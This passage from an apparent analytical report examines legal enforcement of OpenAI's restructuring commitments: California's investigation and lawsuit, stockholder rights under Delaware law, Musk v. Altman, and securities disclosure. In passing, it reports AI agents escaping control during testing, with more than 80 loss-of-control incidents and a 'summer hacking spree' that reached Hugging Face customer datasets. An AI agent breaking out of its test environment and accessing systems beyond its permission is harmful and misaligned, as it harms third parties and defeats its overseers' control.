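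The restructuring agreements gave both states continuing rights. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, senior managers of OpenAI Group PBC must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, and members of the OpenAI Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the state timely information about its operations. The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

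California's agreement with OpenAI sets no penalty for breaking a promise. The state would have to ask a judge in San Francisco to order OpenAI to comply. It could also argue that its own promise not to object to the recapitalization no longer holds, because that promise depended on complete and accurate information from OpenAI. But investors have bought a great deal of stock since the recapitalization, so a judge would be reluctant to undo it.

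Some transactions may fall outside the 21-day notice requirement. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake, but has not clarified whether its own contribution would come from the Foundation's shares. If it did, the Foundation would lose about a fifth of the 26% stake it held at closing. This would not change who controls the company or weaken the Class N shares, so the Foundation might not have to notify California first. The state could still sue over the loss of charitable assets.

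Private groups can ask an attorney general to act but cannot force one to. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of evidence from Musk's trial. California law also lets a private person sue over a charity on the public's behalf if the attorney general consents.

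Anthropic's stated purpose does not make it a charity. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any Delaware company that abuses its powers, but revocation is far too drastic to be a credible response to one disputed safety decision.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California was investigating OpenAI by July 2026, but it did not say why. Bracy (2026) reported in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an article written with Orson Aguilar for EyesOnOpenAI, that the state had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" in reply to a public records request. The article appeared one day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation very probably began before the disclosure. It might have concerned the restructuring agreements.

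The state's later inquiry had a clearer scope. In September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

On November 16 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing models without adequate monitoring. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Thirteen months earlier, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had said that the concessions he secured would ensure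 that "safety will be prioritized".

*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accused the company of obstructing his investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he said it had responded to the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If his account is accurate, the regular meetings under the memorandum had not given the state the information it wanted, and the subpoenas had produced little more.

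The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to charities. For the unfair competition claim, Bonta has to show that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive people. He does not have to show that any director acted in bad faith, so the claim is much easier to prove than a failure of board oversight. For the nuisance claim, he has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. OpenAI can point to Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Bonta's answer is that the next escape could affect almost anything connected to the internet, so the nuisance claim depends heavily on how a judge treats harm that has not happened yet.

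Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each of the two defendants could owe up to $200,000. If a judge instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each could owe up to $2.5 billion. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect, so orders about how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more good than a large fine.

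*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards.

California may obtain records of what employees told the SSC before the attack, and those records would be the best evidence so far of whether the committee's oversight works. A victory for the state would not by itself prove that the directors broke the mission-only rule on safety decisions.

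Other officials are also using consumer protection law. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York, acting for 42 states, had demanded records on advertising and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. The Florida Attorney General sued in June, naming the Foundation as a defendant and seeking to hold Altman personally liable. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) about the July attack defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and board members, so it could cover directors' own records. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

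### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Under Section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, plaintiffs can sue over a failure to balance the interests that a public benefit corporation (PBC) serves only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. If the PBC is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they make up less than 2%.

This makes a listed company much easier to sue. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $30 billion, whereas $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could qualify together. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its stockholders would need 2% of the company, or about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation reported in April 2026.

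Plaintiffs who own enough stock face other obstacles. The claim usually belongs to the company, so they must first ask the board to bring it, or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. They must also have owned stock when the directors made the decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could not challenge the weaker safety policy the company adopted that February. If a plaintiff met both requirements, the directors would still have the safe harbour that protected MPower's board.

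Before suing, a stockholder who has a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing can inspect certain company records under Delaware law, no matter how few shares they own. SB 21 narrowed this right mostly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. These could show that directors never discussed a warning, but they would probably not include the messages in which engineers first raised it.

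Members of the public cannot sue under section 367, even when the charter names humanity as the beneficiary. A person harmed by a model could sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to weigh that person's interests. The Foundation has more than enough OpenAI stock to sue, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would have to decide whether to sue themselves. If the Foundation were unhappy with the company's board, it could replace the directors much faster than it could sue them.

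Section 367 covers only lawsuits to enforce the balancing duty. A stockholder who alleged that OpenAI's directors had considered profit in a safety decision would be trying to enforce the mission-only rule, and so might not need to own 2% of the shares, though no court has ruled on this. Few investors would pay for a lawsuit to make directors ignore investors' interests, but a campaign group could buy a few shares after a listing and sue.

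### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, accusing them of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. By the time of the trial, his main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

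A donor ordinarily cannot sue a charity for misusing a gift, because enforcement is the attorney general's job. Musk argued that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust he could enforce, because he gave them on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for the public. OpenAI denied that the gifts came with such conditions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial, which began in Oakland in April 2026.

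In May an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so that claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk had taken part in discussions about a for-profit company before that. Musk said he would appeal.

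The verdict therefore has very little bearing on the recapitalization, which took place more than a year after Musk sued. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's early promises had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether the nonprofit received a fair price in 2025. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and their claims do not depend on when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans. California's memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

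Musk was a poor substitute for a public enforcer because he owned a competitor that would have gained if OpenAI had lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026), OpenAI asked the attorneys general of both states before the trial to investigate his "improper and anti-competitive behavior". But a public-spirited donor with less money would have struggled to pay for such a case.

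Although Musk lost, the trial produced more public evidence about OpenAI's board than either state had released. The evidence included Kolter's account of the SSC's requests for delay, Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, and details of Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

### What a stock market listing adds

A listed company must publish audited accounts, report important events and disclose its dealings with its directors and officers. If OpenAI were listed, its board would have to say which directors it considers independent and who sits on its main committees. Investors would also learn about large transactions in which directors have a personal interest, which would make contracts like the one with Cerebras easier to examine.

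Listing also increases liability for false statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or misleading omission, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

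Suppose a company like Anthropic had misdescribed who could overrule its trust, and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out. If the buyers of all 1.127 billion shares in the offering still held them, they could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion. The company could reduce this amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall. Even so, it could owe far more than the $1 million California can impose for a violation of SB 53.

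Investors suing over statements made after the offering generally have to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. The rule against such fraud also covers sales of private stock, so OpenAI is already subject to it. General statements such as "we take safety seriously" are usually too vague to support a claim, but a specific false statement that staff monitor every dangerous test could support one. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle accusations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

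Securities law protects investors from deception, so a developer can comply with it and still endanger the public. It could disclose that it may release risky models to keep up with its rivals, then release them without misleading anyone. Investors can also claim little if a near miss does not affect the share price.

EyesOnOpenAI has tried to use these rules to draw attention to the nonprofit's control. It asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks, and Bracy called on the agency to pause the listing or put conditions on it until OpenAI does. She wrote that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. She also criticised the SEC for proposing to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

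Bracy is concerned that OpenAI's charter does not define the safety decisions in which directors must ignore stockholders' interests, so investors cannot tell how often this will happen. She is also concerned that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still appoint the directors through its Class N shares. This is a risk for investors, as Bracy says, but a Foundation with no money in the company would also have less reason to favour profit over safety.

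The SEC can hold up a listing until a company fixes its disclosures, but it does not decide whether a structure serves the public. Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise Altman's business dealings before the listing, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Full disclosure might strengthen the Foundation's position, because investors would find it hard to complain that they had been misled if the Foundation halted a profitable model after the prospectus had warned that it might.

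### OpenAI's first year under the agreements

The first annual report on OpenAI's mission should make it easier to judge whether the company has kept its promises. Anthropic has already published its first such report. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not, and expected it to do so soon after the anniversary of its recapitalization in late October. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but gives no date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026.

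Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. OpenAI's duty to report to the public comes from its agreements with the two states, so they are the ones that can enforce it.

In the same review, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI was complying with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It thought OpenAI might not be complying with three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rated one commitment, on protecting teenagers and others, as partly met, and could not yet judge the remaining three.

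One of those three was the promise of a second director who serves only the Foundation. Paul Christiano's appointment a few days later may have fulfilled it, depending on how one reads the California Attorney General's memorandum, which calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the dual directors should have left the company's board. If it means a director at the deadline, he does qualify. The states could insist on the stricter reading, but outsiders could not.

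Outsiders can fully check some commitments, such as OpenAI's promises to keep its headquarters in California and its founding principles on its website, but the commitments that most affect safety are harder to check.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What they would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the charter; staff let risky tests continue | Minutes showing what directors knew and their reasons |
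| The SSC can halt releases and approve safety actions | Kolter's testimony about two delays | The committee's contract and a list of its decisions |
| The company gives the Foundation the resources it needs | The Foundation's announced hires, none of them for oversight | The services agreement and the number of oversight staff |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Directors' jobs and some of their investments | The board's reasons for treating each one as independent |
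| Three committees have only independent directors | No public confirmation that the committees exist | The members' names |
| Dual directors receive annual training | Nothing | Dates and attendance |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Nothing | Dates and subjects of the meetings |

The critics' case is strongest on resources, because it does not depend on guessing what directors were thinking and OpenAI could easily answer it by naming the people who help the SSC. Some of their other evidence is weaker. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring and has since dissolved four safety teams. But the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in a tax form for 2024, released in November 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's charter, which Not For Private Gain found unchanged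 since the restructuring. The four teams closed over roughly two years, and OpenAI had decided to dissolve at least one of them in 2024, before it signed the agreements.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different structures, all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. OpenAI's first year gives this view some support, since the company resumed dangerous tests and delayed an overdue revision of its safety policy. Its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against this view, although releasing an unreliable model could also have driven customers away. Without the directors' reasons, these decisions don't show clearly how they weighed safety against money.

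OpenAI has answered its critics mostly with safety measures rather than documents about its board. It set up a process for disclosing incidents and asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. OpenAI's embedded assessors are examining its models, safeguards and monitoring, but their announced task does not cover the restructuring agreements. An auditor with access to the SSC's contract, its minutes and the Foundation's staffing records could check most of the commitments in the table without publishing technical secrets.
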